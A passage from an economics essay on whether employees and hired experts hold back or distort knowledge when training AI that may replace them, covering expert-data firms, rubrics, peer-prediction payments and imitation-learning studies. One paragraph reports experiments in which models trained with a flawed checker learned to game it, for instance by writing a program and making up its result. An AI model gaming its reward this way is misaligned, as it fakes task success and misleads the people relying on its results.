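Xu's internship was temporary, so she, like Aldo Cimino, the soup-cooker expert, had little future pay at the firm to protect. But someone who is leaving also has less reason to please her employer, so a grievance she would normally put up with may decide whether she shares what she knows. Meta announced its recordings and its layoffs in the same week, when nobody knew who would be laid off. An employee who expected to lose her job whatever the AI learned had little to protect by hiding her skills,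 and good reason to resent being recorded.

The Oracle employees apparently documented their work without knowing that they would be laid off. If the company had told them first, some might have written less, or asked for better severance while it still needed their documentation.

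## Experts hired by the hour to train AI

Unlike the Oracle employees, lawyers, doctors and bankers who answer a listing from an AI-training firm can weigh the terms, because they know what they are selling and see the hourly rate before they supply anything. Their main risk is that the price of their occupation's work will fall.

### The market in 2026

Three young founders started Mercor in San Francisco in 2023 to match engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying training data. The company has placed tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers, social workers and others in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). It then lost Meta's business because of a data breach, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced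 in November that it had nevertheless raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and Surge AI. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* estimates that Surge, using about 50,000 contractors, took in $1.2 billion from about 12 AI developers in 2024. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor's growth has also depended on the biggest AI companies. A few AI developers are therefore buying work from a very large number of contractors.

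Pay varies widely. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney, $170 to a specialist in condensed matter physics and $120 to a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that a few people earn $1,000 an hour. At the other end, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings offering bilingual workers $10 an hour.

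Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day. If both figures are right, the company was buying roughly 23,000 hours of work a day. It has also said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which comes to around five hours each. Hours vary widely, and some people work full time for a few weeks and then get nothing, but most contractors probably can't live on this work alone.

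### What the experts produce

AI developers first bought large numbers of ratings. As *Feeding the machine* explains, contractors rated a chatbot's answers, and a second model learned to predict their ratings and then rewarded the chatbot for answers with high predicted ratings. Developers still buy such ratings, but an expert's ratings don't include the reasons one legal memo is better than another.

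Programming was easier to teach because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A computer can't check a legal memo or a retirement plan this way, so developers pay experts to write rubrics, which are checklists, usually with points for each item, that a person or another model can use to grade an answer. Labs now need rubrics more than raw text, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

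An expert who writes a rubric for training AI can withhold a lot by leaving out one item. For example, an AI developer might hire an insurance adjuster to write a rubric for grading a model's reports on water damage. She gives 2 points for describing the stain, 3 for explaining the decision and 5 for checking whether the wood nearby is swollen. A report that meets only the first two criteria scores 5 out of 10. If she leaves out the third, the same report scores 5 out of 5, and training will reward the model for writing similar reports.

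Experts also write example answers, called demonstrations, and sometimes explain each step. Others look for questions the model gets wrong. For larger projects, a team of consultants or bankers might invent a company and spend days producing its emails, forecasts and slides, so that a second team can test a model on that company's work. *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's tolerance for risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. The aim was to build systems that replicate advisers' work.

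### Terms that make workers easy to replace

The experts are independent contractors, so a project can pause or end at any time, and they get no sick pay or unemployment benefits. On many Mercor projects, software tracks what they do on their computers during the hours they bill. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe the work in any detail, and they often don't know which developer will get their work.

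Contractors have little power to resist a pay cut. Wilkins reported in *Short Changed* that companies like Mercor were ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at lower rates. On one project for Meta, about 5,000 people were labelling videos for $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, and thousands accepted. Workers have since brought class actions against Mercor, arguing that it controls them so closely that they are legally employees. Workers had already sued Surge and Scale on similar grounds.

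These terms make holding back riskier, because a manager who is unhappy with an expert's work can stop giving her assignments. They also make it harder for experts to act together. A lawyer who can't say what she is working on, for example, will struggle to organise other lawyers to refuse it.

### Why one expert gains almost nothing by refusing

Suppose a developer offers a thousand experts $5,000 each to train a system. If the system succeeds, each expert will lose $20,000 in future income. Each expert's participation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether it succeeds.

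| What she does | Average future income saved | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses alone | $20 | $5,000 |
| Distorts her work, with a 5 percent risk of losing the contract | $20 | $250 |
| Refuses together with all the others | $20,000 | $5,000 |

An expert who cares only about her own income accepts the contract and does the work honestly. Refusing would be worthwhile only if she had a one-in-four chance of deciding the outcome. Distorting her work would need a one-in-eighty chance, even if it harmed the system as much as refusing. But if all thousand experts refused, together they would save $20 million and give up $5 million, leaving each $15,000 better off.

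Leaving out her best rule could still pay if it carried less than a 0.4 percent risk of losing the contract, because her expected loss would be under $20 and she could gain at most $20. But she would earn that much in about fourteen minutes at Mercor's average rate, so a little professional pride would be enough to outweigh the gain.

An employee may have very different incentives. The adjuster who alone knew how to decide her firm's hard claims stood to save $30,000 by holding back and would be paid her salary either way, while the hired expert gets the $5,000 only if she does the work.

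Many hired experts also have less to lose than the example assumes. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI used former investment bankers to teach its models entry-level Wall Street work. If the models learn it, junior bankers and graduates hoping to join them will lose the most. Other experts have already lost their income. Mercor's recruits have included a copywriter who blamed ChatGPT for the disappearance of her job and a television writer whose show had begun drafting episodes with it. Turning down a contract wouldn't bring back their old work, and they needed to pay the rent. Axios also describes workers who expect training AI to keep them employable.

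Experts who most fear AI may never apply for this work, so those who take it are probably less inclined to hold back knowledge than others in their profession. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what an employee would do if her manager required her to train AI.

Hired experts may even reduce the power of employees who do hold back. Foody says Mercor now sells its services to ordinary companies as well as AI labs, and uses the same network of experts for both. An insurer whose adjusters won't explain how to read a water stain could hire adjusters from elsewhere to do it, but it would still need its own staff to explain which leaks it unofficially covers.

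### The Codifier's Curse

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the process by which experts help to automate themselves the "Codifier's Curse". An expert is valuable because she can handle cases that the AI can't. When she corrects the AI's answer to one of these cases, the correction becomes training data, and the AI can handle the next similar case without her. She can train the AI without meaning to, because checking its work is part of her job.

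Their model divides the growth of knowledge that AI can use into two parts:

growth of knowledge = *δ* × *K* × *R* + *β* × *T*

The first part is ordinary research. *K* is the existing stock of knowledge, including public science and companies' private data. *R* is the time people spend on research, and *δ* is how productive that time is. The second part comes from experts. *T* is the time they spend on judgements that nobody can yet reduce to a measurement, and *β* is the share of their know-how that digital systems capture as they work. A company that starts logging every correction raises *β*, so it learns more from the same hours of work.

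The equation counts hours, so it doesn't matter which expert supplies them. Catalini and colleagues argue that the market works roughly this way. Experts as a group would gain by withholding their data, but if one refuses, a competitor with similar experience will take the money. So each expert sells her knowledge while someone will still pay for it. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. In their view, automation of the experts then "proceeds inevitably".

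That comparison holds only if one person's contribution makes little difference. Suppose the other 999 experts have refused. If the developer needs at least 500, the last expert can take the $5,000 without helping the system to succeed, so she should take it. But if one expert is enough, accepting will cost her $20,000 in future income, so she should refuse too. A joint refusal could then hold, in principle, as long as every expert had more to lose than the developer was offering. It would fail if the developer found an expert with less to lose, such as one about to retire.

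The argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that many people share, such as how to draft a standard contract. It's weaker for a skill that only three people in the world have, because they could find one another and agree on a price. Catalini and colleagues say only that the necessary experience is "rarely unique to a single individual".

The model also takes *β* as given, although workers can affect it. An expert who fixes the AI's draft without saying why supplies less than one who explains the correction. The equation also doesn't allow for an expert running out of things to teach. One linguist had been writing three or four rubrics a week for questions that an AI couldn't answer. By late 2025 the AI could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. His project ended, and five months later he still had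 no new work. His hours had become less useful to the developer because the AI had already learned so much of what he and his colleagues knew.

### Test items, agreement and review

Data companies have to judge work by people who know more than they do, so they check experts' answers against known correct answers, compare them with one another, and pay other experts to review the work. Surge tracks each contractor's accuracy on test items, agreement with other contractors, and trust score in real time, according to Sacra.

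A test item is a task whose answer the company already knows, hidden among the others. If 5 percent of items are tests and a contractor falsifies ten answers, she has a 40 percent chance of falsifying at least one test. Test items work well against people who click at random, but less well against an expert who distorts only her rarest knowledge, because the company can't write a test about something it doesn't yet know. She can build up a good score by answering the familiar questions correctly.

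Agreement checks don't require a known answer. Suppose three adjusters separately judge whether a leak was gradual, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But suppose all three learned in the same course that a stain with several rings means a gradual leak. They would all call the leak gradual in the house where a washing-machine hose had split, and the company would record a unanimous wrong answer.

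A fourth adjuster who noticed the dry skirting board would be right but look unreliable. If disagreeing lowers her trust score, she may learn to give the answer she expects the others to give. She would then be keeping her best knowledge from the system because of the quality check, not to protect her occupation.

The same weakness matters for deliberate distortion. An agreement check may catch one expert who gives a false rating, because she will probably disagree with honest colleagues. If many experts falsify the same kind of answer, the check can miss them because their ratings agree. Confidentiality and the size of the workforce make such a plan hard to organise. Withholding needs less organisation, because experts who each leave the same rule out of their rubrics will agree even if they have never spoken to each other.

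Expert review can help with both problems, since a reviewer can ask why the fourth adjuster disagreed. A good reviewer will spot a false rule more easily than a missing one. But reviewers who know enough to judge the work are expensive, and they usually belong to the same profession as the contractors. If contractors have reason to hold back because they fear for the profession's future, reviewers have the same reason to let them.

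### Paying experts to predict one another

Economists and computer scientists have designed payments that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method, called peer prediction, in 2005. It uses each person's answer to predict someone else's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

A simple version, close to one Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, compares two kinds of agreement. Suppose half of an AI's answers are good, and each rater can tell good from bad 80 percent of the time. A rater earns $10 if she and a colleague give the same verdict on the same answer, but loses $10 if her verdict matches the colleague's on an unrelated answer. The penalty removes the reward for agreeing by habit or luck.

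| What she reports | Match on the same answer | Match on a different answer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she thinks, like her colleague | 68% | 50% | $1.80 |
| "Good" every time | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| The opposite of what she thinks | 32% | 50% | −$1.80 |
| The opposite, and her colleague does the same | 68% | 50% | $1.80 |

A rater who saves effort by always choosing "good" earns nothing. One whose lies hurt an honest colleague loses money too, and each lie leaves her $3.60 worse off on average than telling the truth. But two raters who both reverse their verdicts earn as much as two honest ones (last row). The payment also can't correct an error both raters share, because they are paid for predicting each other rather than for being right.

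The basic scheme assumes that a rater cares only about the payment, but an expert who may lose income also has a stake in what the system learns. Suppose she could gain the $20 from the earlier example by falsifying five ratings, with no risk of dismissal. She would do it, because the lies would cost her only $18 in payments. If she had to falsify six ratings, she would lose $21.60, so she would be honest. The company could raise the $10 to keep her honest, but it would have to know roughly how much she stood to gain. For an employee who could save $30,000, the payments might have to be very large.

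### Poor work and the reasons for it

There is good evidence that some people do this work badly. *Feeding the machine* recounts that Edwin Chen founded Surge after he was dismayed by the data he received at Google, Twitter and Facebook, which was full of mistakes by workers on minimal pay. Chen sells expensive data, so he has an interest in criticising cheap data. But low pay is a more obvious reason for those mistakes than a plan to protect anyone's job.

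Answers written by AI are another problem. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and the workers weren't hired for their expertise, so the figure may not apply to a lawyer earning $400 an hour. Chatbots have become far better since then, which makes them more tempting to use and their answers harder to detect.

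Experts on Mercor projects have also used chatbots, although the company forbids it. One retail specialist had to come up with dashboard requests that a model couldn't handle. Her managers cut the target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked a chatbot how to make her request harder, and used another to make the result sound less like AI. The television writer responded to similar pressure by stopping the clock and finishing tasks unpaid. Both were trying to keep their contracts, and an expert who wanted the system to fail would be unlikely to work unpaid to meet deadlines.

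When a contractor copies an answer from a chatbot, the developer can miss out on her expertise just as if she had withheld it, because the answer may contain nothing that models can't already produce. More time or better pay should help if she copies because she is overworked, but neither removes the reason to withhold knowledge if she wants to protect her occupation.

A trial now under way, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), should help explain why online workers use AI in their tasks. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans through Prolific, where experts now make up 30 percent of participants, according to PYMNTS. They will vary the basic pay, the bonus for good work, the tools that discourage AI use and the penalties for it, in 24 combinations. To detect AI use, they will check participants' keystrokes, copying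 and pasting, and writing, and also ask them directly. The trial is due to end in December 2026. It can show whether changing pay or penalties reduces AI use, but it doesn't vary whether participants' answers will train a replacement.

Data companies could check their own records for signs that experts are deliberately distorting their work. Carelessness should increase under tight deadlines and affect easy and hard items alike. An expert protecting her occupation would do well on routine items but leave out the rare knowledge that makes her worth hiring. A company could compare practising lawyers with recently retired ones on the same tasks. If the practising lawyers wrote less detailed rubrics only for work they still sell to clients, even with plenty of time, self-protection would be a plausible explanation.

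### Raters who trained automated raters

The risk of replacement is more immediate, and closer to an employee's, for someone whose regular job is to rate AI than for a lawyer who grades answers for a few hours a week. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 of them. Some said they had been training a system to rate answers automatically, and internal documents seen by WIRED appeared to support this.

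It isn't clear that the automated system caused the layoffs. GlobalLogic told some raters that the project was shrinking, and others suspected retaliation for complaints about pay and conditions. The raters' complaints and attempts to organise are better documented than any effort to spoil their ratings. Each rater was one of many, and one who disagreed too often with the others would have risked her job long before she could delay the system.

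Raters may also not know how their employer judges them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. A rater who doesn't know which mistakes will get her dismissed can't tell how risky a false rating would be. She may avoid anything unusual, including an honest rating that she expects other raters to dispute.

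## Whether holding back changes the finished system

The effect of holding back depends on how the system learns and on where else the employer could find what the worker knows. A rater who gives false ratings to protect her job may have no effect on the system, because many other people rated the same kinds of answers. A system can also lack something important even when everyone in a department cooperates, because nobody thought to ask for it, as happened with some expert systems.

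### Copying people who make mistakes

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is imitation. Developers show a model a situation and what a person did in it, then adjust the model until it gives that action a high probability. When people acted differently in similar situations, the model gives each action a probability that roughly matches how often they chose it. If the model then always takes the most probable action, it in effect copies the most common choice.

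A model can do better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it nearly always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the model can give a sound move a higher probability than any particular blunder. But a model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in those games.

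Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested much worse teachers in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts on a made-up world, each of whom was right about only 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

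When an insurer's question has only two answers, pay or reject, wrong answers can't scatter. If most adjusters give the wrong one, the system will too. Errors also don't scatter when adjusters share a mistake, like the rule about rings that three of them learned in the same course. Random errors tend to average out as more people contribute, but more people with the same misconception only increase the system's confidence in it.

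Withholding can sway such a vote only if nearly everybody does it, while distortion may need only a majority. Suppose ten adjusters each write a page for the system. All of them know that the insurer pays for slow leaks inside walls, but eight want to keep this from the system. If the eight leave the exception out, the other two still mention it and nobody contradicts them, so the system may well learn it. If the eight write that the insurer always rejects these claims, the two honest adjusters look mistaken. But the contradictory pages would give a manager who read them a reason to check old payments, while ten pages that all omitted the exception would not.

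A second experiment by Abreu and colleagues also suggests that silence does less harm than misinformation. The simulated experts each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts but wrote mostly about the subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. It could also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them, though less reliably. It answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, against 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. If an adjuster explains only half of a procedure and a colleague explains the other half, the model may therefore learn all of it.

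### Random and consistent errors in feedback

Systems also learn by trial. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong, and concluded that the structure of its errors matters more than their frequency. In one study, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40 percent of questions, and the model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when the verdicts were right. Some models are less robust, and one collapsed when 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

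Consistent errors can be much worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write out a program and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. But when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as good as with a correct checker.

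If people's ratings work the same way, approving one kind of bad answer does more lasting harm than rejecting one kind of good answer. Adjusters who all approved letters that wrongly refuse to pay for hidden leaks would teach the system to write more such letters. These experiments used automatic checkers, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters. The system learns a bias they share as if it were a real preference, and collecting more ratings doesn't reliably remove it.

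Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about how much errors matter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested controlled errors that changed each time a question came up, so the checker was not consistently wrong about the same questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mainly used a model's wrong answers as reference answers, after checking that they were wrong. Gupta and Joshi think most such conflicts disappear when the types of error are separated. A worker who rates falsely to protect her job would misjudge the same sort of case every time, so her errors would resemble the consistent kind.

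### How many people know the rule

Whether withholding a rule succeeds depends heavily on how many people know it. In the next table, each of the *n* people who know a rule withholds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The last column shows the chance that two or more do, which matters if the firm ignores a rule that only one person mentions.

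| People who know the rule | At least one shares it | At least two share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% |

Even a very reluctant workforce will usually reveal what ten people know, but usually not what only two know. A firm that requires confirmation before it trusts a rule will lose even more of this rare knowledge.

The calculation assumes that people decide separately. If the ten decide as a group, and the group withholds with probability 0.8, the firm learns the rule only 20 percent of the time, the same as if one person knew it. If they decide as a group half the time and separately the other half, the firm learns the rule 55 percent of the time. Workers who coordinate can therefore keep a widely known rule from the firm even if none of them becomes more reluctant to share it.

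A system might also work out a rule that nobody tells it, but only if the rule follows from something else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as an example of facts with no pattern, since knowing a million birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next one. They show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

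The insurer's deadline for reporting a hidden leak is arbitrary. It is two weeks but could as easily have been one or four, so a model can't work it out, however capable it is. A capable model may already know what causes the rings in a water stain, or be able to infer it, because they follow from how plaster dries. The insurer could let the system look up the deadline in a document, but somebody has to write it down first. Rare rules that belong to one firm are therefore the most vulnerable to withholding, because few people know them, other firms can't supply them, and a model can't deduce them.

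### When the missing 5 percent is expensive

The cost of losing a rare rule depends on what happens in the cases it covers. For example, an insurer might receive 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of which involve leaks. Its AI system saves $40 per claim and decides 95 percent of claims correctly. The other 500 are leak claims under exceptions that no adjuster has recorded, and each wrong decision costs $1,000 in appeals, legal fees and lost customers. The system therefore saves $400,000 a year, but its errors cost $500,000.

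| What the insurer does | Claims the system handles | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the exceptions and automates everything | 10,000 | +$400,000 |
| Automates everything without the exceptions | 10,000 | −$100,000 |
| Sends all leak claims to adjusters | 8,000 | +$320,000 |

The system in the second row has excellent accuracy but loses money. The third row shows how the insurer can limit the loss if it knows that the problems involve leaks, even without knowing the exceptions. The adjusters' silence then costs the insurer $80,000 a year and preserves a fifth of their work, which might keep two or three of the twelve employed.

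The insurer may not see the problem in advance. A system can decline to answer when it has few examples of a topic, but this one would have plenty of examples of leaks, and the exceptional claims would look like ordinary ones, so it would reject them with high confidence. The insurer would then learn from the complaints, and every decision it reversed on appeal would become a new example. A type of exception that comes up every week will be discovered soon after launch, but one that comes up every two years might stay hidden, particularly if affected customers don't know they can appeal.

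### Copying the best support agents from their chats

Employers can also use records of past work instead of asking workers for their knowledge. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The paper studies the support assistant that Ekelhart and colleagues cite, using data on 5,172 agents at a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. An outside AI firm had trained the assistant on the company's past chats, which were labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

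The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

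The most skilled fifth of workers didn't become significantly more productive, and they solved slightly fewer customer problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the assistant was offering them their own methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that its advice may also have distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

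Several results suggest that the assistant passed on know-how. Less skilled agents began to write more like the top performers. During software failures, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still worked faster than before they got it, though such failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The time saved also depended on how common a problem was. The assistant shortened chats about the most common topics by about 10 percent, moderately rare ones by 14 percent, and the rarest by 11 percent. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, while the assistant was trained on few examples of the rarest and made no suggestions when it had too little data.

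The assistant learned from chats that already existed, so no agent had to agree to teach it. Agents who wrote those chats before the project began had no reason to disguise how they worked. The study therefore shows how much an employer can get from past records, but not how much wary workers could have kept out of them. It also doesn't show that the assistant could have done the job alone, since agents decided what to send and on average followed only 38 percent of its suggestions.

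The top performers did risk losing some of their bonuses. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, and they warned that companies often raise targets when too many agents meet them. If this company did so, its best agents would face harder targets without having become any more productive. This would be the ratchet effect again, except that the target would rise because their colleagues had improved.

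Records of good work can also get worse without anyone holding back. Top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, so their later chats probably contained fewer ideas of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions of the assistant could suffer, although they saw no decline during the study. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Weaker agents gained most from an AI assistant, while the top fifth got lower ratings and more customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Top agents who used it spent longer away from each chat, apparently because it disrupted how they handled several customers at once. An employer that noticed its best people's recorded work getting worse might suspect them of holding back when its own software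 was the cause.

### Needing fewer human demonstrations

An employer without good records may still need only a little cooperation, depending on what the demonstrations have to cover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that imitation teaches a robot what to do in situations the demonstrator entered, but not in those the robot gets into through its own errors. An expert folding towels rarely drops one, so her recordings don't show how to pick it up. *RaC* (2025) reports that adding more expert demonstrations of the whole task doesn't close this gap, while examples of people recovering from failures help robots learn from less data. A worker who demonstrates a task perfectly but won't correct the robot's mistakes may therefore be holding back the more useful knowledge.

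Software can supply some of those corrections. The method in *PGDG* (2026) starts from a single demonstration of a two-armed task, generates many ways of recovering from errors, and keeps those that pass a physics check. If methods like this spread to ordinary factory work, one willing worker might be enough to teach a task, even if thousands of others would rather not demonstrate it.

Models can also learn to reason from examples that other models wrote. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that worked solutions by a model, even ones that reached the wrong answer, could improve a small model's reasoning more than correct solutions by people, probably because text by another model was easier for the small model to learn from. This reduces the need for experts to show how to reason through a problem, but a model can't accurately describe an insurer's unofficial exceptions if it has never seen an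 account of them.

Other firms' records can fill some of the remaining gaps. If its contracts allowed it, an AI company that works for several insurers could use one insurer's claims to train a system to read water stains, then sell that system to another. But those records wouldn't contain the second insurer's unofficial exceptions, which adjusters hired from elsewhere wouldn't know either.

### Tasks where nobody can check the result

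A system can learn by trial, without demonstrations, if there is a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. A programmer who won't explain how she fixes a certain bug can't prevent a system from trying a thousand fixes and keeping one that passes the tests. The system might even find a better fix than hers.

However, a model can discover the best action through trial and error only if it tries that action at least once. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that a model which starts by imitating people can fail to learn some of the actions they took, unless it has enough demonstrations. It may then never try those actions. A trick that a worker shows only once or twice may therefore be lost, and one she never shows is even harder for the model to find by chance.

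Checking also gets less reliable outside mathematics and programming. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. In medicine and open-ended writing, developers rely more on rubrics and on other models as judges, and both the standards and the verdicts can be wrong.

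Much office work is harder to score than a science question. An insurer may not find out for a year whether a customer whose claim it rejected will renew the policy. The customer and the insurer may never agree on whether the rejection was fair, and two good adjusters may also disagree. If an adjuster settles a claim by phone, the reason the customer accepted may not be on file. The insurer could pay some doubtful claims and reject others at random to compare the results, but it would be treating similar customers differently to learn something its adjusters could quickly tell it. When results are slow, disputed or unrecorded, the employer usually has to ask experienced staff which decisions were good, so it again depends on people who may have a reason not to say.

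## Payments, ownership rights and job guarantees

An employer that depends on experienced staff to say which decisions were good can try to take away their reason for keeping quiet. It can promise that honest answers won't cost them their jobs, pay them for what they teach the system, or let them own and sell the data. The difficulty with all of these is that the employer makes the promise while it needs the staff, but has to keep it when it may no longer need them.

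### Promises about jobs and piece rates

Carmichael and Macleod cited Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, as a firm whose workers did cooperate. According to Colvin (2023) in *A $12 billion manufacturing powerhouse has avoided layoffs for 70 years*, the company adopted piecework in 1914 and promised not to lower a rate unless the method of doing the job changed. Workers could therefore keep earning more by working faster, which Roy's drill operators didn't expect to be able to do. In 1934 Lincoln added a year-end bonus, which averaged about $37,500 in 2022, or two thirds of base pay.

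James Lincoln, who ran the company for decades, later introduced a guarantee of continuous employment, on a trial basis in 1951 and as official policy in 1958. He thought that factory workers feared becoming so productive that some would lose their jobs, and that they would accept new methods if the company removed that fear. The guarantee now covers people in the Cleveland-area plants who have completed a three-year trial period. When Colvin wrote, nobody working at the company had been there for its last layoff.

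Lincoln's job guarantee requires concessions from both sides. Workers have to accept overtime in a boom, and the company can cut their working week to 30 hours in a slump. Lincoln, in turn, keeps people it doesn't need at the time. In one downturn it also moved staff to other work, cut its executives' pay and offered money to Cleveland employees who left voluntarily, according to The Fabricator's *Lincoln Electric announces cost saving measures*.

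Lincoln Electric's written guarantee is much weaker than its record. The plan generally provides work for at least 75 percent of a standard week (Lincoln Electric, 2026). It doesn't apply when events beyond the company's control seriously restrict its operations, and the company can end it at the close of any year with six months' notice. Workers presumably believe the promise because Lincoln has kept it for about seventy years, and an employer starting this year has no such record. Lincoln has laid off staff at companies it bought, and it knows of no other firm that has copied its whole system.

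Lincoln's terms also wouldn't protect an insurance adjuster who trains an AI system. The promise about rates lapses when the method changes, as it would if the system took over half her job. James Lincoln's promise about jobs ruled out layoffs for lack of business, but an insurer that automates its claims may need fewer adjusters even when it has plenty of business. She would need a promise that her employer won't end her job or cut her pay because of anything the system learns.

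That promise would remove most of her reason to hold back, and it need not be ruinously expensive for the insurer. If one adjuster in ten leaves each year and the insurer doesn't replace them, a department of twelve shrinks to about seven in five years without any dismissals. The insurer pays for the slower reduction in staff, and people who would have become adjusters also lose out because nobody is hiring them.

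A job guarantee also doesn't give staff a reason to teach each other. Lincoln's supervisors rate every worker for the bonus, and the ratings must average 100, so a 110 for one person means lower ratings for others. A coil winder who shows a colleague a better technique may reduce her own share of the bonus. Lincoln tries to offset this by including cooperation in the rating.

### Severance for training a successor

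Some employers have paid departing workers to train their replacements. In October 2014 Disney told about 250 technology workers in Florida that it would lay them off. Many of their jobs went to immigrants on temporary visas, brought in by an Indian outsourcing firm. The contract Disney gave the workers, which Preston (2015) quotes in *Pink Slips at Disney. But First, Training Foreign Replacements*, offered a "stay bonus" of 10 percent of severance pay to those who stayed for 90 days and kept doing their jobs satisfactorily, which for many meant training a replacement.

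One man said his successors recorded what he did for the first 30 days, worked beside him for the next 30, and did his job for the last 30 while he made sure they were doing it correctly. During that last month, anything he had left out could show up while he was still there to explain it, though a fault that occurs once a year probably wouldn't have.

If his severance was $40,000, the bonus was $4,000. A bonus that small could be enough because Disney was ending his job whatever he did, so *L*, the income he would lose by sharing what he knew, was already close to zero. The bonus only had to outweigh the trouble of teaching and his resentment, and he did find the training humiliating. Preston's account doesn't establish whether anyone held anything back when training their replacements. At Northeast Utilities, a power company where workers also reported training their replacements, staff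 had to agree not to criticise the company publicly to get severance. People who held something back in such cases are therefore unlikely to talk about it.

Disney's method cost the company little but hurt the workers, about 90 of whom found no new job there by Disney's own count. It also depended on surprise. Some workers called to the meeting expected a bonus, and a supervisor who didn't know about the layoffs later wrote one of them an excellent review. People who have heard such stories may start holding back knowledge as soon as a manager asks them to document their work, before anyone mentions severance.

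### How a firm can avoid paying a completion bonus

Gans and Landry's proposed completion bonus works differently because the employer offers it while the worker still has something to protect. A large enough bonus removes her reason to obstruct, but only if she trusts the firm to acknowledge that her help completed the system.

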